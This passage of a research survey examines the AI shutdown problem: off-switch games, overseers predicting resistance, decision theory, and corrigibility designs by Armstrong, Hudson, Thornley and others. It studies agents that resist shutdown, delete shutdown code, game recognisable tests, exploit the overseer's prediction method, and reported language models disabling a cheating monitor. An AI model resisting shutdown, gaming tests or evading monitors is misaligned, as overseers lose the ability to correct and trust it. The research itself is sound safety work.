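If the robot always asks, regardless of which product it has, the overseer should approve only if the worktop is laminate, because cleaning oak is worth -0.5 on average. The expected payoff is then (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. The two do better if the robot asks only when it has oil soap and switches itself off when it has bleach. She can then infer from its question that it has oil soap, so she approves for both oak and laminate, and the expected payoff rises to (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

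To make its questions informative, the robot has to give up cleaning laminate with bleach. If it could name the product, the payoff would be 4/6. The overseer also has to be right about the robot's policy. If the robot asks with either product and she takes every question to mean oil soap, she will approve bleach on oak. The payoff then falls to 1/6, which is worse than if she had inferred nothing from the question.

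When the agent asks the overseer a question, it therefore gives her both the decision and information. When she learns more by other means, the most useful thing for the agent to tell her may change. Garber and colleagues suggest this as one way to understand why an agent may ask a better-informed overseer less often.

In Benavoli and colleagues' signalling game, information flows from the overseer to the agent instead. They find that the overseer has no incentive to lie about her preferences.

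### An overseer who ignores the signal

Garber and colleagues also consider an overseer who judges each proposal on her own evidence and infers nothing from the fact that the agent has asked. They justify this with level-k reasoning, a model of how people with limited foresight play games. A level-0 player moves at random, a level-1 player responds best to a level-0 opponent, and players at higher levels respond to opponents at lower ones. A level-1 overseer assumes the agent moves at random, so she learns nothing from its question. In experiments they cite, people who could not coordinate beforehand tended to reason at level 1 or 2. Her verdicts are also easy to calculate, unlike the best joint plan.

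Giving this overseer more information can lower the payoff. Suppose she knows only whether the worktop is limestone. If it isn't, cleaning is worth 0.25 on average, so she approves. The robot foresees this and asks only when it has oil soap, for a payoff of 1/2. Now suppose she can also tell oak from laminate. She will stop any cleaning of oak, so the robot's best response is to defer more often, asking with either product. The payoff falls to 1/3. An overseer who interpreted the robot's questions correctly could get 1/2 in both cases.

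Giving the robot more information never lowers the payoff when the overseer ignores the signal. Her verdicts do not depend on the robot's policy, so it can treat them as a fixed part of its environment and disregard any information it doesn't need.

Further steps of reasoning would not help the better-informed overseer. The robot already responds to her as well as it can by asking with either product. If she worked this out, she would conclude that its questions contain no information and give the same verdicts as before. The two would stay at 1/3 unless they agreed on the better plan.

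Garber and colleagues conclude that if the robot could choose what this overseer observes, it would have an incentive to keep her from learning whether the worktop is oak or laminate, even though it shares her interests. They compare this to earlier examples in which an AI assistant tampers with a person's sensors. The loss of payoff is small here, but an agent that controls what its overseer sees could undermine many of her later verdicts.

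### Predicting resistance before running the agent

An overseer can also use her model of the agent before the agent acts. She only has to predict whether it would leave her a usable off switch, not its individual moves. If she predicts that it would not, she doesn't run it.

Garber and colleagues vary what the players know, and Agrawal and colleagues vary the number of agents, but no published off-switch game seems to include an overseer who makes this kind of prediction. A simple calculation shows how one might work. Suppose the agent has its own score, which is 10 if it runs unchecked, 6 if it runs under oversight, and 0 if it doesn't run. It either complies, by leaving the switch usable, or resists. The overseer predicts which it will do, and is right with probability r whether the agent complies or resists.

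- A policy of complying is worth 6r, because she runs a complying agent only when her prediction is right.
- A policy of resisting is worth 10(1 - r), because she runs a resisting agent only when her prediction is wrong.

Complying is the better policy when r is greater than 10/16, or 0.625. If r is 0.7, complying is worth 4.2 and resisting 3. If r is 0.9, the figures are 5.4 and 1.

Partial prediction can therefore be enough. Unlike in the original game, the agent does not need to share her interests or be unsure what she wants. But the accuracy she needs depends on how much the agent loses by accepting oversight. She would have to be right 91 per cent of the time (10/11) if running under oversight were worth only 1 to the agent, but only 53 per cent of the time (10/19) if it were worth 9.

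As with verdicts, a single accuracy figure can mislead, because the agent's better policy depends on how often the overseer runs agents of each kind. Complying is better if she is less than 0.6 times as likely to run a resisting agent as a complying one. A very cautious overseer who runs 40 per cent of complying agents and 20 per cent of resisting ones meets this condition, because complying is worth 2.4 and resisting is worth 2. An overseer who predicts that every agent will comply gives agents no reason to comply, however accurate her past predictions.

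### Newcomb's problem

These figures compare policies before the overseer decides. Once the agent is running, she has already decided, and the agent can get 10 by resisting or 6 by complying, so it is not obvious why it should still comply.

Philosophers have argued about a similar choice since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A person may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already examined the person and put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected them to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both (Neal, 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*).

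Two theories of rational choice give different advice:

- Evidential decision theory judges an action by the results to expect given that one takes it. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take one box can expect $900,000 and people who take both can expect $101,000. The theory favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.
- Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about. The choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both always yields $1,000 more, however accurate the predictor is.

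People who favour taking one box point out that they are the ones who leave rich. People who favour taking two argue that a friend who could see into the opaque box would tell you to take both, whether it was full or empty. Neal defends the causal answer, which is to take both, by comparing it to the choice of a woman who enjoys smoking and believes that a lesion causes both the habit and cancer. Quitting would not remove the lesion, and almost everyone agrees that, given these beliefs, she should smoke.

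In the shutdown case, the overseer's decision to run the agent corresponds to the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, and the extra 4 from resisting corresponds to the thousand. An agent that follows causal decision theory will resist, because resisting cannot undo the overseer's decision to run it.

Evidential decision theory does not solve the problem either, because a running agent already knows what the overseer predicted. It is like a person facing two transparent boxes who can see the million. According to Neal, supporters of both theories widely agree that such a person should take both boxes. Evidential decision theory would favour complying if the agent had to choose without knowing whether the overseer had run it, since its choice would then be evidence of her prediction.

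The timing of the agent's choice may therefore matter more than which of these theories it follows. Both theories would favour complying at any r above 0.625 if the agent could fix its policy before the overseer made her prediction, but both favour resisting if it can reconsider while it is running.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, is an attempt to avoid this reversal. Roughly, an agent that follows it treats its choice as the output of a procedure, and takes into account that an accurate predictor has worked out what that procedure would do. Such an agent would presumably still compare 6r with 10(1 - r) once it was running, and would comply. This requires the overseer's prediction to depend on how the agent reasons. If she judged the agent only by which company had built it, its reasoning would not have affected her decision.

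The theory behind this is unfinished. Demski and Garrabrant list trustworthy predictions of an agent among the major open problems in decision theory. They also describe a difficulty for any agent that knows its own behaviour. An agent certain that it will comply gives resisting a probability of zero, so it cannot calculate what to expect given that it resists without dividing by zero.

The overseer needs to know which decision theory the agent's behaviour fits more than which theory is right, since an agent that resists for sound philosophical reasons is no easier to stop. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, write that philosophers offer little guidance on how to build an agent that follows a particular theory. They cite research in which one common type of learning system behaved more like a causal reasoner, and other research on learning methods that lead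 to evidential behaviour. A developer would have to find out which kind of behaviour a given training method produces.

### Tests the agent cannot recognise

Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the person's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, someone deciding between the boxes could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulated one. The simulated person's choice would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so Neal concludes that causal decision theory also recommends taking one box in this version.

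Conitzer and Oesterheld apply the same idea to AI agents that can simulate each other. One agent may give another $10, which is tripled, and the second may then return some of the $30. The second agent normally has no reason to return anything, so the first has no reason to give. But the second agent might be a simulation that the first is running to see whether it would return the money. If so, the first agent will make the real gift only if the simulation returns money.

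An overseer could do something similar by placing the agent in an imitation of its real surroundings and running it for real only if it complies there. Suppose the agent cares only about the real run and cannot tell it from the test. If it is in the test, complying secures a real run, worth 6 if it complies again, and resisting loses that run. If it is already in the real run, resisting gains it 4 more than complying. A causal agent that gives probability p to being in the test will therefore comply if 6p > 4(1 - p), that is, if p is above 0.4.

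The overseer may not have to test every agent. Suppose she tests two out of every three and runs all three, because they all comply. The agents then face the choice on five occasions, two of which are tests, so any one occasion has a 0.4 chance of being a test. If she tested a smaller share, an agent could do better by sometimes resisting. Philosophers disagree about whether to calculate such probabilities by counting occasions. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that, to a first approximation, this method leads to good decisions with causal decision theory, while its main rival does so with evidential decision theory.

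An agent that can recognise the test gets the full 10 by complying during it and resisting afterwards. The method therefore depends on how closely the test imitates real conditions. Researchers have begun to measure how often current models notice that they are being tested.

### Commitments and readable code

An agent that could act before the overseer made her prediction might have a reason to give up its means of resisting. If she can verify that it has done so, she will run it, and it will get 6. Keeping the means and using them is worth 10(1 - r), which is less than 6 whenever r is above 0.4. A commitment she can verify therefore reduces the accuracy she needs from 0.625 to 0.4.

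A promise alone would not have this effect. Once the agent was running, it would still compare 10 with 6, unless breaking the promise carried a penalty of more than 4. The commitment has to penalise the option heavily enough or remove it, for example by having the agent hand over the passwords it would need to copy itself to another computer. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a related process called disarmament, in which players take turns giving up some of their options and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. They warn that the players must schedule the steps carefully so that neither gains by stopping partway.

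An agent can also make its policy credible by letting others read its source code. Researchers have studied this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the version with readable code, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

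The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, and a player who submitted anything else would face defection. But this equilibrium is fragile, because even a trivial difference between the two programs makes both defect. A more robust program cooperates without simulating 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Without that 1 per cent, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

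An overseer who could read an agent's code might run the agent only if the code showed that it would comply. A developer who wanted the agent to score well would then have to choose between a complying program worth 6 and a resisting one worth 0. Any temptation the agent had to resist while running would no longer matter, because the developer would have chosen a program that complies anyway. As Conitzer and Oesterheld observe, this approach requires the designers to be rational and leaves open how the agent should reason.

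It also requires the overseer to find the relevant property in the code, which may be no easier than working out Deep Blue's moves from its program. She could instead use the simplest equilibrium and run only exact copies of a program that has passed her tests. But every update would then require new tests, and even an exact copy could meet a situation that the tests did not cover.

### When the agent knows how she predicts

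If the agent knows how the overseer models it, it can shape that model. This is the main objection to relying on her prediction, because she will probably have measured r on agents that did not know her method. Her accuracy may be much lower for an agent that does.

Neal discusses a story in which knowing the prediction method makes the predictor's stated accuracy irrelevant. A predictor called Cassandra is right about 99 per cent of contestants. She asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and the contestant says yes. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that her opaque box is empty before she chooses. She can no longer use the 99 per cent figure to judge what to expect if she takes one box. For this reason, Neal counts a situation as a genuine Newcomb problem only if nothing the person knows, including the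 method of prediction, affects how likely the prediction is to be right given their choice.

Cassandra's contestant answers honestly and learns the significance of the question too late to benefit. An agent that understood the question beforehand could give whatever answer would get it running. Suppose that, among agents that don't know her method, the overseer correctly identifies 90 per cent of those that would comply and 90 per cent of those that would resist. Complying is then worth 5.4 to the agent and resisting 1. If learning which answers she looks for raises a resisting agent's chance of getting past her from 10 to 60 per cent, resisting becomes worth 6. To keep resisting from being worth more than complying, she would have to catch at least 46 per cent of the resisting agents that know her method.

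Her overall record might give little warning. If 5 agents in 100 were resisters of this kind, she would still judge 87.5 per cent of the agents correctly. The record would also be hard to check, because she never finds out whether the agents she declined to run would have resisted.

An agent can also exploit her method by acting at random. Suppose she runs any agent that is more likely to comply than to resist. An agent that randomly resists 49 per cent of the time will always get to run, and can expect 0.51 × 6 + 0.49 × 10 = 7.96, which is more than the 6 it would get by always complying. Neal mentions two rules for Newcomb's problem that would prevent this. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random. In Aaronson (2013), the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the person's chance of taking only that box. If the overseer ran each agent with a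 probability equal to its chance of complying, the agent that resists 49 per cent of the time could expect only about 4.1, and always complying would be best. But she would then need to estimate that chance accurately, which is harder than making a yes-or-no prediction.

The objection is strongest when the overseer relies on what an agent says about itself or on how it behaves in tests it can recognise, because the agent can change both without changing what it will do later. The objection is weaker when her evidence comes from something the agent could not change without also changing whether it would resist. Verification that the agent has lost the means to resist is evidence of this kind, and code that she can understand would be too.

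Some agents would not want to mislead the overseer. If r rose from 0.7 to 0.95, the value of complying would rise from 4.2 to 5.7, while the value of resisting would fall from 3 to 0.5. A complying agent therefore gains from being easy to predict and has a reason to help her examine it. She could treat reluctance as a warning sign, although an agent that intends to resist will also volunteer for any examination it expects to pass.

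## Designs that leave the agent no preference about the switch

Whether an agent leaves its switch usable has mostly depended, so far, on how good its overseer is. In the off-switch game her verdict must be accurate enough to be worth waiting for, and an overseer who screens agents before running them must be able to spot the ones that would resist. Several researchers have looked for designs that drop this requirement. They want an agent with nothing to gain or lose from the switch, which would stop when told to even if the overseer was mistaken. (Other designs go further and rank shutdown above the task, or make it the agent's goal.)

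### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Utility indifference, an early design of this kind, came from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It starts with an agent that is scored on how well it does its job if nobody presses the shutdown button, and on how cleanly it stops if somebody does. If the agent expects to score 10 by working and 2 by stopping, it would give up as much as 8 points to prevent a press. If it expected to score more by stopping, it would try to cause a press, perhaps by alarming its programmers.

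The designers could add a fixed bonus of 8 to the shutdown score, but they would have to know in advance how well the agent was going to do. If it found a way of working that was worth 50, it would again be 40 better off with the button unpressed. Arbital's *Utility indifference* gives this as the reason why fixed scaling fails: designers cannot foresee the agent's best policies. Armstrong's solution was to let the agent calculate the bonus itself:

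bonus = best expected normal score - best expected shutdown score.

The bonus is now 50 - 2 = 48, so the agent expects 50 whether or not anyone presses the button, and nobody has to predict what the agent will do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found a flaw in this design. The shutdown score is subtracted to calculate the bonus, so the bonus grows as shutdown gets worse. Suppose the agent deletes the code that makes it shut down, so that pressing the button would lead to a disaster with a shutdown score of -100. The bonus rises to 150 and the agent still expects 50. The agent loses nothing, and it gains if the deletion frees memory for its job. It therefore has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any system it creates. If it judged the future by today's bonus instead, it would disapprove of later versions of itself that recalculated the bonus. An overseer who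 can only partly predict the agent may well miss the deletion, because the switch would look normal until she pressed it.

Some simple learning agents are indifferent to interruption without any bonus. Arbital describes a result by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong about two common learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA. A Q-learning agent values each situation by the best next step available from it, so an interruption does not make the situation look worse. A SARSA agent values a situation by what actually happened next, so it may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, although a small change to the method corrects this. The result covers only agents that cannot modify themselves, so it does not apply to an agent that can delete its shutdown code.

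Another variant gives the two scores fixed weights, say 75 per cent for the normal score and 25 per cent for the shutdown score, however likely a press really is. The agent then can't gain by changing the probability of a press. But it can buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, and because the agent gives that outcome a weight of 75 per cent, it acts as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning the lottery. Preventing this requires the agent to ignore anything that might affect whether the button is pressed.

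### Two subagents and one button

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a design of this kind in 2024. Their AI contains two subagents, one whose goal is to do the job and one whose goal is to shut down. Both must agree to any action, and if they don't, the AI takes a default action such as doing nothing. Each subagent plans as if an outside intervention had fixed the state of the shutdown button, whatever else happens in the world. The first assumes the button will stay unpressed, and the second assumes it will be pressed.

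The two subagents first bet on whether the overseer will press the button. Each is sure of winning, so each agrees that the winner will control the AI afterwards. If the overseer presses the button, the stopping subagent takes over.

Until then, each subagent can veto anything worse for it than the default. Suppose the default is doing nothing, which is worth 0 to the working subagent and 5 to the stopping subagent. A factory that ignores the button would be worth 10 to the working subagent and 0 to the stopping subagent, so the stopping subagent vetoes it. A factory that closes down when someone presses the button would be worth 9 and 6, so both agree to build it. Neither subagent tries to influence the button, because each plans as if nothing could influence it.

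The example works only because the stopping subagent prefers the second factory to doing nothing. If closing that factory left a mess that lowered its value from 6 to 4.9, the stopping subagent would veto that factory too, and the AI would never do anything. Wentworth and Lorell list the choice of default action among their unsolved problems.

An AI that plans with false certainty that nobody's decision could affect the button would make bad bets against anyone who knew better. Wentworth also expects the AI to have causal decision theory's usual difficulties in cases like Newcomb's problem, which could matter if the overseer tests simulated copies of the AI.

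This design appeals to an overseer who can only partly predict the AI because it doesn't depend on her verdicts being good. However, it doesn't protect her. Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, since each expects the reading to favour it, so the AI has a reason to keep the signal clear. But neither subagent has a reason to protect the button itself or the people who might press it, so nothing in the design would count against the AI killing those people as a side effect of its work.

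### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to rewrite an agent's goal so that the agent accepts changes to it, including shutdown. In the paper's example, a robot must cross a grid to reach a target. One tile on the direct route sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designers forbid the robot to refuse a request, it detours to the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it may loop back over the tile to trigger more.

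The transformation has four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any request at no cost. This removes any reason to spend effort on blocking requests in other ways.
2. For each action, predict how well the agent would do under its original goal if it took that action and refused all requests.
3. Reward the agent with this prediction whether it actually refuses or accepts, and add a small bonus for accepting.
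4. Give the reward as soon as the agent has chosen, and make the agent care only about this immediate reward.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, the tile triggers a shutdown request half the time, and the bonus for accepting is 0.1.

| What the robot does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes directly, refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Goes directly, accepts requests | 5 | 10.1 |
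| Makes the detour, refuses requests | 9 | 9 |
| Makes the detour, accepts requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes directly to the target and stops if asked, as its designers wanted. It can still carry out long plans although it optimizes only the immediate reward, because the prediction in step 2 already includes the long-term results. Hudson proves that the transformed goal does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests a change. The agent also lets people interrupt an action partway through.

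The proof assumes that the agent's original goal does not include keeping that goal for its own sake. It also assumes that requests arrive through channels the designers have designated, and that blocking those channels leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. Otherwise, the agent could block them and do just as well as if it had left them alone. The comparison of performance further assumes that an action has the same results whatever goal the agent has, which may be false if people treat a correctable agent differently. An extension covers any new agents that the agent builds, but it requires a list of the actions that would create uncorrectable ones.

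In gridworlds (simple tile-based simulations), agents trained on transformed goals usually accepted designated shutdown requests while still heading for the target. Agents trained in the standard way, or with rewards for accepting requests, almost never did. Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. He gave the models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they meant to cheat. When told to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

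These models were following a description of the goal, so the result is weaker evidence about what training would produce. The design also adds a risk, because it gives the agent a way to refuse shutdown without penalty and relies on a small bonus to keep the agent from using it. If training failed to instil the bonus, the overseer would have given the agent a means of resisting shutdown.

Partial prediction matters less here than in the off-switch game, because the agent accepts a mistaken shutdown request as readily as a correct one. The overseer only has to make sure that every way of blocking her has some downside for the agent; she doesn't need to list them all. But Hudson notes that an agent may still prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect of another action, and that it may do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to stop.

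### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves three theorems, each showing that an agent meeting certain conditions will have some reason to interfere with its shutdown button. A safe agent therefore has to break at least one of each theorem's conditions.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If it would rather the button stayed unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it would rather have the button pressed, it will reliably try to cause that. The theorem applies to an agent that meets six conditions:

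- Its preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care, apart from the consequences, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- It does not mind which of two equally good outcomes becomes more likely.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
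- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.

An agent could avoid this theorem's conclusion by having no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows why that is difficult for a useful agent. It keeps the conditions on available options and transitivity, and adds completeness, which means that whenever the agent has no preference between two options, it regards them as exactly equal. Any improvement to one option would then make the agent prefer it.

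Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It may run for a short or a long time, and either run may yield 0 to 5 facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. When the running time is the same, the agent prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs. In many situations, it will then want the off switch pressed or want it left unpressed.

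The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will give up some progress towards its goal now in order to interfere with the button. It again assumes completeness, transitivity and preferences that do not depend on other options. It also assumes that the agent judges a run only by how far it achieves its goal at each step and by when someone presses the button. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which seems a low standard for a useful agent. Suppose also that it values running for an extra day without discovering anything the same as being shut down a day earlier. It will then give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, if this allows it to discover 101. An agent that cared equally about both days would give up as many as 100.

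Patience makes an agent more useful, and also willing to give up more to control its off switch. Designers could train an impatient agent, but it would be less useful, and they would still have to ensure that interfering with the switch always required a greater sacrifice than even this agent would make.

Another option is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the switch. Thornley doubts that this could give real assurance. An agent trained not to block the button could still use misleading arguments, make threats, set up a decoy button or create copies that ignore the real one. Even after training against each of these methods, nobody could tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion to interfering or only a list of forbidden methods. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from taking an unusually good opportunity. The problem is worse when the overseer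 can only partly predict the agent, because she cannot train against methods she has not foreseen.

Armstrong's indifferent agents violate the condition that an agent's preferences not depend on which options are available, because the bonus that makes them indifferent depends on what they could achieve. Thornley chose instead to give up completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.

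### Preferences only between runs of the same length

An agent with incomplete preferences can have a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them is slightly improved. Somebody torn between becoming a nurse and becoming a violinist may still be torn if the nursing job offers an extra £100 a year. If she had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra £100 would have decided it.

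Thornley's design gives the agent preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run's length is the time before someone presses the button. The fact-finder still prefers 5 facts to 4 when both runs are short or both are long. But it has no preference between any short run and any long one, even if the short run yields no facts and the long one yields 5, so it no longer has the 30 preferences that caused the trouble.

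In a real choice, the agent is usually uncertain when it will be shut down, so Thornley adds a rule called timestep dominance. The agent compares two options separately for each time the button might be pressed. If one option is at least as good for every such time, and better for some, the agent must prefer it.

Suppose the agent can leave the button alone or spend some effort on blocking it.

| | Total score if stopped early | Total score if stopped late | Chance of being stopped late | Expected total |
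|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total will block the button. Under Thornley's rule the agent leaves the button alone, because doing so is better by 1 whether the stop comes early or late. Blocking only makes a late stop more likely, and the agent puts no value on that. Thornley's central hypothesis is that all resistance to shutdown also uses up resources, and that the agent could always do better by spending them on its task, however long it runs before the stop.

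The hypothesis could fail if resistance brought some other benefit. Suppose blocking the button meant taking over a computer room, and the extra computing power raised the score for a late stop from 2 to 3.1. Neither option would then be better for both lengths, so the rule would not apply. Thornley has suggested that the agent should choose by expected total in such cases, which would favor blocking, at 2.79 against 1.2. The design is still safe if the agent could use the computers and leave the switch alone, since that would be even better for each length. It is at risk when the agent can get the benefit only by also taking control of the switch.

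The agent can still plan for the long term under this rule. It can choose an investment that loses a little if the stop comes early and gains a lot if it comes late, because that investment is better at some run lengths and worse at others. The agent will also wait for a gap in the traffic before it crosses a road, because a car accident is not a press of the button and does not change the length of the run.

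But such an agent will be reckless about being shut down. Suppose it can earn 1 honestly or steal 2, and the theft would probably lead the overseer to stop it. Stealing scores higher for any given length of time before shutdown, so the agent steals. Thornley accepts this as unavoidable, because an agent that cares only about scores and lengths, and stays honest to avoid shutdown, would also disable its shutdown button. He points out that people can still stop the agent and retrain it to count theft as a loss. The agent also won't give up any of its score to hide what it has done, which helps an overseer who couldn't predict the theft but can recognise it afterwards.

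Hudson objects that the design does not ensure the agent is correctable, because it treats a tiny chance of running on after a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. The design does ignore how likely each run length is, because it compares options separately for each one. A small advantage in a run that almost certainly won't happen is therefore enough to stop one option from dominating another.

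### Training an agent to choose at random

An agent that picks at random between a longer and a shorter run presumably has no preference between them, and Thornley's training method relies on this. The agent plays the same small game several times, and the developers erase its memory after each round. Each time it chooses a length that it has already chosen in the series, it gets a smaller share of the usual reward. Without memory of earlier rounds, it can't alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to choose between them at random. Within each length, it still earns more by doing the task well.

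The method also assumes that an agent that chooses at random between two outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley expects ordinary training to encourage this. A robot sent for coffee may take either of two identical cups, and its owner will be happy with both. If the robot paid the barista to hand it the left one, its owner would rightly give it a lower score for wasting her money.

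Carissa Cullen and colleagues, Thornley among them, tested the method in 2026. In gridworlds of the kind that Thorstad describes, an agent collects coins for a limited number of moves and can extend the game by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. The experiments used two measures:

- Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time and 0 for one that always chooses the same length.
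- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. An agent that always collects as many as it could in the time scores 1.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both. This shows that an agent can learn to do a task well without learning to prolong it, at least when the task is small and the choice of lengths is explicit. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent would choose at random if it had discovered its own way to delay shutdown.

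### Whether a capable agent would fill the gaps

A common objection to preferential gaps is that they let an agent trade its way to a worse position. Suppose the fact-finder expects a long run with 5 facts. If someone offers to swap this for a short run with 5 facts, the agent may accept, since it has no preference between the two. If someone then offers to swap the short run for a long run with 4 facts, it may accept again for the same reason. It now has a long run with 4 facts when it could have kept one with 5. A sufficiently capable agent, the argument goes, would notice this weakness and fix it by completing its preferences. The preference for longer or shorter runs might then return.

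Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself without filling the gaps in its preferences. It only needs a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the long run with 5 facts, it would refuse the long run with 4. It would still have no preference between short and long runs.

Critics have answered that an agent with this policy is effectively maximising a complete set of preferences over whole histories, including which offers it has refused. Thornley grants that any agent can be described this way, but says that the description doesn't matter for safety, which depends on whether the agent will give anything up to change when people shut it down, and this one will not. His reply seems to remove the pressure that the objection relies on, but it leaves open whether an agent that went on learning or modified itself would keep the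 gaps in its preferences for as long as people needed them.

### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad questions both whether agents need such designs and whether the benefits of the designs outweigh their drawbacks. He concentrates on agents that might cause a catastrophe, and argues that the First Theorem implies little about them without further assumptions. The theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. A request would give an agent that respects people's preferences a reason to comply, as Thorstad argued above, and it would also change what the agent believes. If a person urgently asks an agent to shut down, that is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and many agents would then prefer to stop. Concluding that agents would still resist requires assuming that they would badly misunderstand what people want, or would hardly care. Thorstad says that this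 is a much stronger claim than saying that agents will sometimes fail to do what people want.

The argument about evidence repeats the reasoning of the off-switch game, so it is weak when the overseer often stops actions because she doesn't understand them. The argument about respect for people's preferences holds even when her judgment is inaccurate, provided that training has produced that respect.

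Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Krámar about agents in situations they never met in training. For any scoring rule that favours shutdown in a new situation, there is another that fits the training equally well but swaps the value of shutting down with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, most of the rules that fit will favour staying on. The conclusion that agents will probably resist shutdown assumes that training is equally likely to produce any rule that fits. Thorstad considers this implausible because trained systems learn general features of situations, so a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one.

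The other complaint is about performance. Thorstad compares Thornley's agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he would be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores the effect of his choice on whether he goes to jail. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can for each length of time it might run before shutdown, but ignores its own influence on that length.

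Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and gets 100. An agent trained to be neutral extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet it receives the maximum usefulness score of 1. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could contain any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

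How much this loss matters depends on whether the overseer would have allowed the longer run. If the agent can extend its run only by evading her, the design is meant to make it give up the coins. If she would gladly have let it continue, the loss is a waste. Thornley's agent treats the two cases alike. Thorstad concludes that people should find out how likely agents are to resist before they accept such a loss. Hudson's transformation may lose less performance if its assumptions hold, since it lowers performance only after somebody has asked for a change.

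### Why indifference does not help the overseer judge

In all these designs, the agent's willingness to stop doesn't depend on how good the overseer's verdict is, but she still has to give one. If she approves everything, she is no better off than without a switch, however indifferent the agent is to being stopped. In Hudson's experiment with language models, the transformed goal almost eliminated attempts to disable the monitor, but the models still tried to cheat 92 per cent of the time. They did no harm because the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts to cheat.

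Indifference can discourage an agent from warning its overseer. Suppose Thornley's agent notices a fault in its work that the overseer has missed. Reporting the fault would take time and lower the agent's score by 1 no matter when she stopped it, and the only other effect would be to make an early stop more likely. Timestep dominance rules out the report for the same reason that it rules out blocking the button. Hudson's agent would not write the report either unless its original goal rewarded reporting. Designers who want the agent to keep the overseer informed have to make that part of its task.

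## Designs that put shutdown ahead of the task

An agent that is indifferent to its switch obeys a stop command because it loses nothing by stopping. Other designs accept that the agent may lose a great deal, and rank obedience above everything it could lose. They usually do this with a lexicographic ordering, which works like the order of words in a dictionary, where "azure" comes before "baby" whatever letters follow the first. The agent compares options by its highest-ranked aim and considers the next aim only to break a tie, so no gain in a lower aim can make up for any loss in a higher one.

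### Why a large penalty is not enough

Suppose the overseer tells an agent to shut down. The agent gets a bonus of 100 for obeying, or 10 for each task it completes by refusing. The table compares this agent with one that ranks obedience first. The second agent's scores are pairs, with obedience (1 or 0) first and the task score second.

| Tasks left | Finite bonus: obey or refuse | Ranked: obey or refuse |
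|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 or 50: obeys | (1, 0) or (0, 50): obeys |
| 11 | 100 or 110: refuses | (1, 0) or (0, 110): obeys |
| 1,000 | 100 or 10,000: refuses | (1, 0) or (0, 10,000): obeys |

A larger bonus would only postpone the refusal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an infinite bonus would make the agent useless. Infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its work from a bad one. The ranked agent still can, because it ranks (1, 20) above (1, 10). Its values are called non-Archimedean because some gains are too large for any number of small gains to outweigh.

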